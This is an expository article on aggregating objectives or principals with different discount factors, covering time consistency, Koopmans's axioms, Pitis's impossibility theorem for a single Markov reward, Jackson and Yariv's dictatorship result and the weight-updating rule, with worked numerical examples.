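# Combining objectives that have different discount rates

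## Discount factors, Markov rewards and consistency over time

The problem of combining objectives that have different discount rates arises in both economics and reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent learns by trial which actions bring the most reward. A household must decide how much to save when one partner is more impatient than the other, and a country must decide how fast to spend an oil fund whose owners disagree about how much the future matters. A software agent may act for several people or organizations, called its principals, or pursue several subgoals, some urgent and some slow. An objective here is any one thing to pursue, and each objective has its own time preference, meaning how much more an earlier reward counts than a later one.

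The agent has to take one action at a time, so it needs some way to combine the objectives. Theorems in both fields show that no single score per step can in general do this while respecting every unanimous judgement and never leading the agent to reverse its own plans. The agent therefore has to give up at least one of these requirements. It can hold to its first plan, re-plan at every date with fixed weights, impose one time preference on everybody, or keep the objectives separate.

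The usual way to express time preference is a discount factor, γ, which multiplies the value of a reward once for each step of delay. A higher γ means more patience. A discount rate expresses the same information in another form. A rate of 10% per step, for example, corresponds to γ = 1/1.1, or about 0.91.

### Rewards, policies and the one-step recursion

Reinforcement learning usually models the world as a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives this process five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that what comes next, including the reward, depends only on the current state and action. A reward that meets this condition is a Markov reward.

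A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. Its value is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it brings in:

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

Everything after the first term is γ times a sum of the same kind, started one step later. The best achievable value of a state therefore satisfies a one-step recursion, the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

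where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The recursion spares the agent from comparing whole futures. It needs only the reward in hand and the value of wherever it lands next. Memory turns out to be unnecessary too: Rawat credits David Blackwell with the 1965 proof that, when the available actions are finite in number, some optimal policy looks at the current state alone.

In Rawat's running example, a manager runs a bus engine that is at either low or high mileage, and each period keeps it or replaces it. Keeping a low-mileage engine earns 1, and half the time the engine moves to high mileage. Keeping a high-mileage engine earns 0.2 and leaves it at high mileage. Replacement costs 0.5 and returns the engine to low mileage. With γ = 0.9, the optimal values are 5.34 at low mileage and 4.31 at high mileage. The manager should replace a high-mileage engine, since replacing it is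 worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 5.34 = 4.31, while keeping it one more period is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 4.31 = 4.08.

If γ is 0.5 and everything else stays the same, keeping the worn engine forever is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4. A low-mileage engine is worth only 1.47, so replacement yields −0.5 + 0.5 × 1.47 = 0.23, and the manager should never replace. The better choice changes at a γ of about 0.61. Two owners who agree on every cost, payoff and probability could therefore still give the manager opposite instructions if their discount factors differ.

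A reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), a rough measure of how far ahead a discount factor reaches. The total is 2 at γ = 0.5, 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The first three steps carry 87.5% of the total weight at γ = 0.5 and 27% at γ = 0.9. A reward ten steps away keeps 35% of its value for the patient owner (γ = 0.9) and about 0.1% for the impatient one (γ = 0.5). Simply adding the two owners' discounted sums therefore favours the patient owner, whose steady income of 1 per step counts as 10 against the other's 2.

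### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

Exponential discounting weights a reward t steps away by γᵗ, with one constant γ. Hyperbolic discounting uses the weight 1/(1 + kt) instead, where k sets how steeply value falls at first. With k = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, so the first step of delay halves the value, while the step from 30 to 31 reduces it by about 3%.

Hyperbolic discounting produces preference reversals. Given a choice between 1 now and 1.1 a step later, a hyperbolic agent with k = 1 values the options at 1 and 1.1/2 = 0.55, so it takes the 1. If both options are delayed by thirty steps, it values them at 1/31 ≈ 0.0323 and 1.1/32 ≈ 0.0344, so it prefers to wait. The options tie at a delay of nine steps. An exponential agent never reverses its preference, because it values the later option at 1.1γ times the earlier one at any delay. It always takes the 1 when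 γ = 0.9 (a ratio of 0.99) and always waits when γ = 0.95 (a ratio of 1.045).

Present bias is being more impatient about a delay that starts now than about the same delay later. People often show it, and Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, trace economists' interest in hyperbolic models to observed violations of exponential discounting. Phelps and Pollak introduced a popular variant, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, in 1968. It applies one extra penalty to everything that is not immediate and otherwise discounts exponentially.

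Both comparisons above are made at the same date, though, before the agent has waited thirty steps. Whether it actually takes the 1 at step 30 depends on whether it measures delays from the current step or from the original date, which the list of weights does not specify.

### Time consistency, time invariance and stationarity

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, distinguish three properties that much of the literature conflates. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, had already distinguished them for single dated payments, whereas Millner and Heal define them for whole streams of outcomes. Let h be the history so far, c and c′ two possible future streams, and Vₕ(c) the value the agent puts on c after history h. Let (a, c) be the stream that starts with outcome a and continues with c one step later.

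- **Time consistency**: Vₕ(a, c) ≥ Vₕ(a, c′) exactly when Vₕₐ(c) ≥ Vₕₐ(c′). If the agent prefers a plan today, it still prefers the rest of that plan tomorrow, once a has happened.
- **Time invariance**: Vₕ(c) ≥ Vₕ(c′) exactly when Vₕₐ(c) ≥ Vₕₐ(c′). The agent ranks possible futures the same way whatever the date and whatever has gone before.
- **Stationarity**: Vₕ(a, c) ≥ Vₕ(a, c′) exactly when Vₕ(c) ≥ Vₕ(c′). At a single date, putting the same outcome in front of two streams, and so delaying both by a step, does not change which one the agent prefers.

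Any two of these properties imply the third. The definitions involve three comparisons between c and c′: the one the agent makes today about starting now, the one it makes today about starting after a, and the one it makes tomorrow. Time consistency requires the second and third to agree, time invariance requires the first and third to agree, and stationarity requires the first and second to agree. If any two of these pairs agree, all three comparisons agree, so the remaining property holds.

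An exponential discounter with a fixed γ has all three properties. For such an agent, Vₕ(a, c) = u(a) + γVₕ(c), where u(a) is the immediate value of a. Stationarity holds because u(a) cancels when comparing two streams that both start with a, and multiplying by a positive γ preserves their order. The agent also uses the same value function at every date, so it is time invariant, and time consistency follows. Other agents can have one property without the others, but the properties are easy to confuse because the textbook agent always has all three.

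| Agent | Stationary | Time invariant | Time consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, same γ at every date | yes | yes | yes |
| Hyperbolic, clock restarts at every date | no | yes | no |
| Hyperbolic, clock runs from the first date | no | no | yes |
| Exponential, but γ drops from 0.95 to 0.9 overnight | yes | no | no |

The hyperbolic agent that restarts its clock plans to wait for the reward of 1.1 but takes the reward of 1 at step 30. The one that keeps its original clock still applies weights of 1/31 and 1/32 at step 30, so it waits as planned, although it would have taken the 1 if the same offer had come at step 0. The agent in the last row also abandons a plan to wait, but not because of present bias.

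Halevy found people of this last kind. First-year economics students at the University of British Columbia chose between a payment of $10 or $100 and nearby amounts a week later. They made this choice for an immediate payment and for a payment four weeks off, then faced the immediate choice again after four weeks. Comparing the two early answers tests stationarity, comparing the two immediate choices tests time invariance, and comparing a student's advance choice for week 4 with the choice made in week 4 tests time consistency. Of the 117 students in the main analysis, more than half were time consistent, but only about three-quarters of those were also stationary. About half of the time-inconsistent students had stationary preferences, so their reversals must have come from preferences that shifted with the date. Halevy suggests that unforeseen needs for cash may explain some of this. Students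 knew that either their early or their late answer might determine their payment, which gave them a reason to repeat their answers as a hedge. A second treatment with 59 students removed that incentive and found the same pattern.

Stationarity seems much less compelling than time consistency as a requirement of rationality. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a person whose preferences about having wine on day 10 violate stationarity, even though the person never disagrees with their later self about whether wine on that day is better than none. Schwarz thinks stationarity has no intuitive appeal. It matters mainly for its role in the mathematics.

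### Koopmans's axioms

*Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (Koopmans, 1960) shows that five simple postulates about a ranking of infinite consumption programmes imply impatience, at least for broad classes of programmes. The postulates are that utility changes continuously with the programme; that what happens in the first period makes a difference (sensitivity); that the ranking of outcomes in one period does not depend on outcomes in other periods (no complementarity); that the ranking is stationary; and that there is a best programme and a worst one.

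Much of the argument depends on stationarity. In an example from HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, stationarity means that a planner who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow must also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31. The same source interprets sensitivity ethically, as a requirement not to ignore one generation's loss just because it is a single period out of infinitely many.

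The exact exponential formula requires somewhat more than impatience. Koopmans's treatment had technical gaps, such as not specifying which programmes the ranking covers, and Bleichrodt and colleagues closed them. Their two substantive conditions are stationarity and an independence condition, under which trade-offs between the first two periods do not depend on what follows. Together with technical conditions on continuity and the remote future, these hold if and only if the ranking can be represented by a discounted sum with a unique constant factor γ between 0 and 1.

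The result concerns one ranking at one date. Koopmans and two co-authors wrote in 1964, in a passage that Millner and Heal quote, that the postulates are "concerned with only one ordering", the one that guides present decisions. The postulates allow tomorrow's ranking to have a different γ.

### The reward hypothesis

In reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single scalar reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out when this is true. It begins with the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of expected utility: the agent can compare any two prospects; its preferences contain no cycles; mixing two prospects with the same third one does not change their ranking; and for any three prospects, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the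 middle one. These axioms guarantee that some reward exists, but it may depend on the entire history. A Markov reward exists if and only if a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, also holds. This axiom requires that putting the same transition t before two futures scales the difference in their values by a fixed factor γ(t), between 0 and 1. Value then obeys u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), which is Bellman's recursion again, with a discount factor that may vary from one transition to the next. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) restates the result and adds that Markov rewards are attractive in practice because they suit dynamic programming and so fit a wide range of existing planning and learning algorithms.

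Using several discount factors can conflict with the fifth axiom. For example, the two engine owners have γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and each future's score is the sum of their values. If future A beats future B by 1 for the impatient owner and loses by 1 for the patient owner, the two futures tie. Adding one uneventful step before both changes the gaps to 0.5 and −0.9, so B now leads by 0.4. A single discount γ(t) could not break the tie, because multiplying a gap of zero by γ(t) leaves it at zero.

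## The theorems: why such objectives cannot share one Markov reward

The kind of conflict the two engine owners had can also spoil an agent's whole future. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example about procrastination. Each day an agent either works or plays. Its play objective gives a reward of 0.5 for a day of play and 0 for a day of work, with γ = 0.5, because play is much less appealing if it is delayed. Its work objective gives 0.3 for a day of work and 0 for a day of play, with γ = 0.9, because the benefits of work arrive late anyway, so one more day's delay hardly matters. There is only one state, so the agent faces the same choice every day.

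Suppose the agent values a plan by working out its discounted sum under each objective and adding the two.

| Plan | Play objective | Work objective | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

Playing forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1, and working forever is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3. Each day of play before the work starts multiplies the 3 by 0.9. Of all possible plans, including those not in the table, the best is to play today and work from tomorrow on. A day of play t days from now adds 0.5 × 0.5ᵗ to the total, while a day of work adds 0.3 × 0.9ᵗ. Play adds more today (0.5 against 0.3), but work adds slightly more tomorrow (0.27 against 0.25) and continues to add more every day after that.

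So the agent plays today. If it replans each morning with the same objectives and the same equal weights, it gets the same table and again decides to play that day and start work the next. It therefore plays forever, which is the worst of the four plans, worth 1.00, even though its calculations are correct and its objectives never change.

No Markov reward with a positive discount factor can reproduce the table's ranking, in which "play once, then work" (3.20) beats both "work forever" (3.00) and "play twice, then work" (3.18). Under the Bellman recursion, putting the same day of play in front of two plans keeps them in the same order. Adding a day of play to the start of "work forever" gives "play once, then work", and adding another gives "play twice, then work". So if playing once beats not playing at all, playing twice must beat playing once, three times must beat twice, and so on. The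 best action depends on whether the agent has already had its day of play, which the state does not record. Without memory, the best the agent can do is work every day, for 3.00.

Objectives with different discount rates can be impossible to combine into one Markov reward even when they reward the same things. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice (γ = 2/3) and Bob (γ = 1/3) run a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can expand it once. In the year of the expansion each of them pays $1 million and earns nothing, and in every later year each earns $6 million. Alice would prefer to expand at once, which has a discounted value of $11 million to her, compared with $9 million for never expanding. Bob would prefer never to expand, which is worth $4.5 million to him, compared with $2 million for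 expanding at once. Their values add up to $13 million if the agent expands at once and $13.5 million if it never does, but the total is highest, at $14.11 million, if the agent waits exactly two years and then expands. An agent that sees only the current state cannot follow this plan, because the unexpanded hotel looks the same in all three years. It can choose at random instead, and expanding with probability 1/4 each year gives an expected total of $13.67 million.

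Bahmani and colleagues prove that in this setting an agent can always achieve the highest possible sum by choosing actions based only on the current state and the number of steps so far. An algorithm can find such a policy in polynomial time if the discount factors are not too close together. Ignoring the step count does not make the computation easier, because deciding whether a memoryless policy can reach a given total is NP-hard, even with two principals who receive identical rewards.

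An agent that forgets falls about 6% short of the best total in the work-and-play example and about 3% short in the hotel example, if the owners use the coin. Both are toy examples, and Pitis leaves the general size of the loss to later work.

### The axioms

Both examples add up the objectives' values, and a sceptic might suspect the adding. Bahmani and colleagues simply take the sum as the thing to maximise. Pitis derives it from axioms. (Bahmani and colleagues describe Pitis's analysis as being about several discount factors within one agent, but it covers several principals just as well, and one of Pitis's own examples is a household robot that serves a married couple.)

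The axioms concern rankings of prospects. A prospect is the random course of events that results when an agent starts in state s and follows a policy Π, which may depend on the past and may involve chance. Each objective has a ranking of prospects and of lotteries over them, and the task is to combine these rankings into one.

1. Expected utility. Each objective's ranking, and the combined one, satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Every ranking then has a value function V, and the better of two lotteries is the one with the higher expected V. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, like a temperature scale.
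2. Dynamic consistency. This is time consistency, stated for policies. In state s, "take a, then follow Π" beats "take a, then follow Ω" exactly when Π beats Ω from T(s, a), the distribution over next states after action a. Each objective satisfies this, and the combined ranking must satisfy it too.
3. Pareto indifference. If every objective is indifferent between two prospects, so is the combined ranking.
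4. Unrestricted domain. The method of combining has to work for any objectives that individually satisfy the expected-utility and consistency axioms, including objectives that conflict and have different discount factors.
5. Sensitivity. Each objective counts for something. With the others held fixed, some change in its ranking would change the combined ranking.

The procrastinator violates dynamic consistency because today it prefers to work tomorrow, but when tomorrow comes it prefers to play. Pareto indifference is weaker than the usual Pareto condition, since it applies only when every objective is indifferent between two options. Pitis chose the weaker condition to allow for deviant objectives. If everyone except a sociopath is indifferent, the combined ranking may go against the sociopath's preference.

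### Harsanyi's theorem and the general Bellman form

Two older kinds of result turn these axioms into formulas. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if all the rankings satisfy the expected-utility axioms and the combined one respects ties, the combined value is a weighted sum of the individual values. With the subscript 0 for the combined ranking:

V₀ = c + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …

Here c is a constant and the w's are the aggregation weights. Pareto indifference means two prospects with the same scores on every objective must have the same combined value, so V₀ can depend only on the scores V₁, V₂ and so on. A fifty-fifty lottery between two prospects has the average of their scores, and by the expected-utility axioms it also has the average of their combined values. A function that preserves averages in this way is a weighted sum plus a constant. Sensitivity requires every weight to be nonzero.

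The weights are the same whatever the state and whatever the policy. This matters a great deal in the proof below.

Harsanyi's theorem rules out some natural ways of being fair. For example, an agent might add the square roots of the values to spread benefits more evenly. Such an agent would sometimes rank two prospects equally but prefer a coin toss between them to either one, which the expected-utility axioms forbid. The theorem also assumes that all the objectives use the same probabilities, so it fails when principals have different beliefs about the world. Pitis avoids this problem by evaluating everyone's objective with one set of probabilities, such as the agent's own.

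The other formula is the Bellman recursion with a discount factor that may vary with the state and action, the form already met with the reward hypothesis. Any ranking that satisfies expected utility and dynamic consistency has a reward R(s, a) and a positive number γ(s, a) such that

V(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + γ(s, a) V(T(s, a), Π)

where aΠ means "take a, then follow Π". To see why, fix s and a and let only the continuation Π vary. The left-hand side scores continuations as seen from today, and V(T(s, a), Π) scores them as seen from tomorrow. By dynamic consistency, both put the continuations in the same order, and lotteries over continuations too. Two expected-utility scales that agree on every lottery can differ only in their zero and their unit. The shift in the zero is R(s, a) and the ratio of the units is γ(s, a).

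### The proof

Fix a state s and an action a, and let Π and Λ be two ways of continuing after a. Let x₁ and x₂ be the amounts by which Π beats Λ for objectives 1 and 2, measured from the next state. The proof uses two methods to calculate the amount by which "a, then Π" beats "a, then Λ" in the combined ranking, measured from s.

Apply Harsanyi's theorem first, and the combined gap is w₁ times the gap for objective 1 plus w₂ times the gap for objective 2, all as seen from s. Then apply the Bellman form to each objective. The reward R(s, a) is the same for both continuations and cancels, which leaves

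gap = w₁γ₁x₁ + w₂γ₂x₂

Now apply the Bellman form first. The combined gap is γ₀ times the combined gap as seen from the next state, and Harsanyi's theorem splits that into its parts:

gap = γ₀(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

The two expressions must be equal for every pair of continuations. For a pair between which only objective 2 is indifferent, x₂ = 0, so w₁γ₁ = w₁γ₀. Since w₁ is not zero, γ₁ = γ₀. The same argument for a pair between which only objective 1 is indifferent gives γ₂ = γ₀. The two objectives must therefore have the same discount factor. But the unrestricted domain axiom allows them to have different ones, so no combined ranking satisfies all the axioms.

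The proof also has to show that such pairs exist, and it uses lotteries to do so. Suppose three continuations Π, Λ and Ω are worth 1, 0 and −1 under objective 1, and −1, 0 and 3 under objective 2. A fifty-fifty lottery between Π and Ω is worth the same as Λ under objective 1 and 1 more than Λ under objective 2. If the lottery instead gives Π with probability 0.75, it is worth 0.5 more than Λ under objective 1 and the same as Λ under objective 2. Suppose also that both objectives have weight 1 and that their discount factors are 0.5 and 0.9. One step earlier, the combined gap between the first lottery and Λ shrinks from 1 to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, while the gap between the second lottery and Λ shrinks from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The combined discount factor would therefore have to be 0.9 for the first lottery and 0.5 for the second.

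The proof holds even if the combined discount factor varies with the state and the action. Both tosses follow the same action in the same state, so they share one factor γ₀(s, a), which would have to equal both 0.9 and 0.5. Adding more states gives more factors to choose, but the same conflict recurs in each state.

Philosophers and economists have long argued about independence, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom on mixtures, and about dynamic consistency. An agent that maximises an expected discounted sum of Markov rewards satisfies both, and Pitis notes that this standard model of reinforcement learning is more restrictive than the axioms require. Rejecting either axiom therefore does not make a single Markov reward possible. Anyone who wants one has to relax the condition on ties or the condition on sensitivity instead.

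The theorem concerns a general method of combining objectives, and some particular pairs can be combined without conflict. If the patient and the impatient engine owner agree on the best policy, for example because a new engine costs almost nothing, either owner's reward will produce it. Conflict arises when the objectives favor different actions or, as with the hotel, the same action at different times.

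### Agents that choose at random

The axioms describe an agent that has a definite ranking of its options and could always pick the top one. Many learning agents instead pick at random, with better options more likely, as a language model does whenever it samples its next word. Pitis extends the theorem to the Boltzmann policy, a common form of this behaviour.

The extension starts from choice probabilities that satisfy Luce's choice axiom, which states that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. Each option can then be assigned a positive number Ω, with the chance of choosing it proportional to Ω. Pitis defines the preferred option as the one with the larger Ω and its utility as V = k log Ω, for some constant k. The chance of choosing an option is therefore proportional to exp(V/k), which is the Boltzmann rule. Learning systems that use this rule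 generally compute V by a Bellman recursion, and designers who combine several such systems commonly add their utilities, in line with Harsanyi's theorem. So the same contradiction arises whenever the discount factors may differ.

Randomness reduces the procrastinator's problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the agent chooses each morning between "play once, then work" (3.20) and "work forever" (3.00), with k = 0.1. The odds in favour of play are e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, so the agent plays on 88% of days. Its life is worth about 1.24, compared with 1.00 for playing every day and 3.00 for working every day.

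Pitis offers this extension as a practical result rather than a claim about rationality. Luce's axiom has simple counterexamples, and choosing options in proportion to their merit is clearly irrational in some situations.

### The same obstacle in economics

Economists ran into the problem sixty years before Pitis. Stephen Marglin in 1963 and Martin Feldstein in 1964 both found it hard to derive one constant discount rate for a planner whose citizens differ in patience. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011; journal version 2015) gives the sharpest later result.

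In their model, a group shares a single stream of consumption, such as a public budget or a household's spending. Person i values the stream (c₁, c₂, …) at the sum of δᵢᵗuᵢ(cₜ), where δᵢ is the person's discount factor and uᵢ gives the person's utility from consumption in one period. A collective utility function V scores streams for the group. Jackson and Yariv place two main requirements on V. Unanimity means that if everybody prefers one stream to another, V ranks it higher. Time consistency, as they use the term, means that adding the same consumption to the start of two streams never changes their ranking, and that periods in which two streams are identical do not affect their ranking. They prove that a smooth V can meet both requirements only if it uses the discount factor of one particular member. If no two members have the same discount factor, V must be dictatorial, meaning that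 it ranks all streams as that member does.

The proof begins with Koopmans's result that a ranking with these consistency properties is a discounted sum with one constant factor. The remaining question is which factor the planner can use. A compromise looks attractive, so suppose that the members have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 and the planner uses 0.7. Start from a constant stream and make a small change to it: 0.48 units more now, 1.40 units less one step later, and 1 unit more the step after that. If the units are small enough, a person with discount factor δ values this change in proportion to

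0.48 − 1.40δ + δ²

This is 0.03 at both δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, so both members want the change. At δ = 0.7 it is −0.01, so the planner refuses. The impatient member likes the extra consumption now, the patient member likes the extra at the end, and neither minds the lower consumption in between as much as the planner does.

The numbers come from writing the expression as (δ − 0.7)² − 0.01. For any other compromise factor d, (δ − d)² minus a small enough number gives a change that every member wants and the planner rejects, unless d equals some member's discount factor. Jackson and Yariv use a similar construction, with more consumption early and late and less in between, and then show that the planner must also have the same one-period utility as the member whose discount factor it uses.

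The construction requires at least three periods. With two, the only tradeoff is between now and later, and a planner can use the average discount factor without ever overruling a unanimous group.

"Dictatorial" has a milder sense here than in most of social choice theory, where a dictator's preferences prevail whatever anyone else prefers. Pakhnin (2021), in *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, points out that Jackson and Yariv's dictator is whichever member the collective ranking matches for a given set of preferences. A rule that always adopts the preferences of the member with the median discount factor is therefore dictatorial in their sense, even though that member may differ from group to group. The rule still ignores how patient the other members are, except for whether they are above or below the median.

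Zuber (2011), in *The aggregation of preferences*, reached a closely related conclusion for people who each have their own stream of consumption. If a social ranking satisfies the Pareto condition, does not depend on history and is time consistent, it must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and each member's utility must be a sum over periods. The ranking can also be stationary only if everyone has the same constant discount rate. Zuber doubted that real preferences would often meet such strict conditions.

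| Result | What the rankings compare | What follows if discount factors differ |
|---|---|---|
| Zuber | separate consumption streams, one for each person | the social ranking cannot be stationary |
| Jackson and Yariv | one consumption stream that everybody shares | the collective ranking follows one member |
| Pitis | policies in a Markov decision process, with chance | no combined ranking meets all the axioms |

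These settings differ in ways that affect the proofs. A shared stream is a special case of separate streams in which everyone consumes the same thing. This restriction makes Jackson and Yariv's task harder, because the planner cannot give impatient people more early and patient people more later. They note that their theorem implies a version of Zuber's, but not the reverse. In a Markov decision process, the agent takes actions that change which states it can reach, rather than choosing directly from a list of streams. Outcomes also depend on chance, and discount factors may vary by state and action. Pitis uses lotteries to show that the combined value is a weighted sum. Jackson and Yariv's planner faces no uncertainty, and they rely instead on the smoothness of the utility functions and the variety of possible streams.

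Pitis's conclusion that no combined ranking exists seems stronger than Jackson and Yariv's conclusion that only a dictatorial one does. The difference comes from the sensitivity axiom. Without it, the weight w₂ may be zero, the second half of Pitis's proof no longer applies, and γ₀ = γ₁ is consistent. This solution is dictatorial because the combined ranking follows the first objective alone.

Jackson and Yariv also compare combining discount rates to combining beliefs. Discount weights over periods resemble probabilities over possible states of the world, and Philippe Mongin showed in the 1990s that a group whose members assign different probabilities cannot in general merge them into one shared set. The resemblance is only conceptual, since neither theorem follows from the other.

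### Equal discount factors and the hidden premise

None of these theorems counts against adding up rewards when the objectives are equally patient. If γ₁ = γ₂ = γ, a weighted sum of the two values breaks up into

w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ = (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂) + γ(w₁V₁′ + w₂V₂′)

where V₁′ and V₂′ are the values from the next state on. The agent can use w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ as an ordinary Markov reward, with γ as its discount factor, and every axiom holds. The same goes for discount factors that vary by state and action, as long as all the objectives vary together. In Jackson and Yariv's model, too, a group whose members share a discount factor can simply average their one-period utilities. Designers can therefore go on weighting and adding rewards wherever one discount factor suits every objective. Pitis complains that earlier work on merging decision processes assumed this without giving a reason.

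The proof also assumes that the past is irrelevant once the state is known, a premise that is not among the axioms and that Pitis calls Markov preference. Ranking prospects requires this assumption because a prospect consists only of a state and a policy, not how the agent reached the state. In an earlier paper, Pitis supported the premise with a thought experiment modelled on John Rawls's veil of ignorance. The agent imagines being in a state before all the others and choosing which state to start in and which policy to follow there. If the agent's preferences do not depend on history, the ranking still holds without the imaginary state.

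The proof uses the premise at one point, where it keeps w₁ and w₂ the same before and after the action. If the weights may depend on history, γ₀ no longer has to equal both discount factors, and Pitis proves that some set of such weights always satisfies the other axioms. After its day of play, the procrastinator would then give play less weight relative to work and start working as planned.

Millner and Heal find the same premise in Jackson and Yariv's theorem. The collective utility function V does not depend on the date or on past consumption, so the planner must rank futures the same way at every date. What Jackson and Yariv call time consistency is therefore stationarity and time invariance combined. A collective ranking that gives weight to people with different discount factors cannot be stationary. Since time consistency in the usual sense and time invariance together imply stationarity,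 the group must give up at least one of them, but it can give up time invariance and remain time consistent. The subtitle of Jackson and Yariv's article, *The Necessity of Time Inconsistency*, thus holds only for groups that rank futures the same way at every date. Jackson and Yariv come close to saying this in a footnote, where they remark that their definition resembles the usual one when people evaluate streams the same way in each period.

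### The premises and the responses

With the hidden premise written out, each of the four responses to the theorem corresponds to a premise that it gives up.

- Markov preference, or time invariance. An agent that holds to its first plan lets its ranking of futures depend on the date or on what has already happened.
- Dynamic consistency. An agent that re-plans at every date with the same weights judges each morning alike, and accepts that it will sometimes abandon yesterday's plan.
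- The Pareto condition. An agent that imposes one discount factor overrules judgements on which all the objectives agree, as the planner with a factor of 0.7 did. Pitis raises the possibility that there is an objectively correct time preference. In that case the agent would be correcting the objectives before combining them, and it would be the unrestricted domain that shrinks.
- A complete ranking, which is part of the expected-utility axiom. An agent that keeps the objectives separate can say that one plan is better for work and another for play, without always having an answer to which is better overall.

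Giving up sensitivity would also remove the contradiction, but the agent would then serve one objective and ignore any that discount differently.

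## First position: hold to the plan made at the start

The procrastinator that re-plans each morning ends up playing forever, which by its own measure is much worse than working forever. People who care most about time consistency would give up something else to avoid this. They think the agent should find the best plan once, using its starting weights, and then carry it out. In the work and play example, that plan is one day of play followed by work.

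An agent could hold to its first plan by storing it and never reconsidering it. It is more useful, though, to know what later preferences would lead the agent to choose the same plan if it replanned every day. The weights it uses to aggregate its objectives must change over time, and the requirement of time consistency determines how they change.

### The rule for updating the weights

The impossibility proof calculated one gap in two ways and kept the weights the same before and after the action. Suppose instead that the weights after the action are w₁′ and w₂′. As before, x₁ and x₂ are the amounts by which one continuation beats another for each objective, measured from the next state, and γ₀ is the combined discount factor. The two calculations now give

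w₁γ₁x₁ + w₂γ₂x₂ = γ₀(w₁′x₁ + w₂′x₂)

This has to hold for every pair of continuations, so the terms must match one by one:

w₁′ = w₁γ₁/γ₀ and w₂′ = w₂γ₂/γ₀

Both new weights contain the same γ₀, so it doesn't affect the balance between the objectives. The agent therefore only needs to multiply each objective's weight by that objective's own discount factor at every step. Pitis proves that weights updated this way satisfy all the remaining axioms after every history, whatever the starting weights. The only other updates that work are this one with all the weights multiplied by a common number.

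The rule also resolves the conflict between the two lotteries in the impossibility proof. Their gaps were 1 and 0.5, but shrank to 0.9 and 0.25 when measured one step earlier. If the weights after the step are 0.5 and 0.9 instead of 1 and 1, the later gaps become 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which match the earlier ones. A combined discount factor of 1 then fits both lotteries.

In the work-and-play example, both weights start at 1, so a day of play (0.5) counts for more than a day of work (0.3). After one step, the weights are 0.5 and 0.9. A day of play now counts for 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a day of work for 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent starts working, as it planned. It keeps working because play's weight falls faster than work's.

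| Steps taken | Play's weight | Work's weight | Play's share of the total | Reward play would need to match a day of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 36% | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.590 | 5% | 5.67 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.349 | 0.3% | 107 |

The objective that discounts the future least comes to dominate the plan. Play never loses its influence completely, but by the tenth step a day of play would need a reward of more than 107 to displace a day of work worth 0.3.

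A higher starting weight on play only delays the switch to work. Each extra day of play requires about 1.8 times as much initial weight, because 1.8 is the ratio of the two discount factors. The agent plays for three days before it begins to work if play starts with a weight of 2, and for five days if it starts with a weight of 10. Principals bargaining over such an agent might therefore benefit from examining each other's discount factors as closely as the weights.

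### What the rule gives up

Millner and Heal reach the same rule without using lotteries. Their planner chooses a stream of consumption for a group and adds up the members' discounted utilities, with weights that may depend on the past. If two streams both start with outcome a, the immediate value of a cancels, and today the planner compares the continuations by w₁γ₁V₁ + w₂γ₂V₂. Tomorrow, the planner compares them by w₁′V₁ + w₂′V₂. The rankings agree for all continuations exactly when the new weights w₁′ and w₂′ are proportional to w₁γ₁ and w₂γ₂.

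Their Proposition 1 scales the weights so that they always add up to 1. After τ steps, person i has the weight

wᵢγᵢ^τ / (w₁γ₁^τ + w₂γ₂^τ + …)

For work and play, this formula gives the shares in the table. By the second half of the proposition, time invariance holds if and only if the weights never change. The planner cannot meet both conditions if at least two members with different discount factors have positive weights.

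Millner and Heal assume a weighted sum, while Pitis derives it from the axioms. Pitis also lets discount factors vary with the state and action, so the weights can depend on what the agent has done. In Millner and Heal's setting, each person has one constant discount factor, and the weights depend only on how much time has passed.

This makes the rule less like turn-taking than the work-and-play example suggests. With constant discount factors, play's weight falls as time passes, whether or not the agent has played. Suppose the agent has to work on the first day because its games console is broken. On the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9, the same as after a day of play, so the agent works again and never gets to play.

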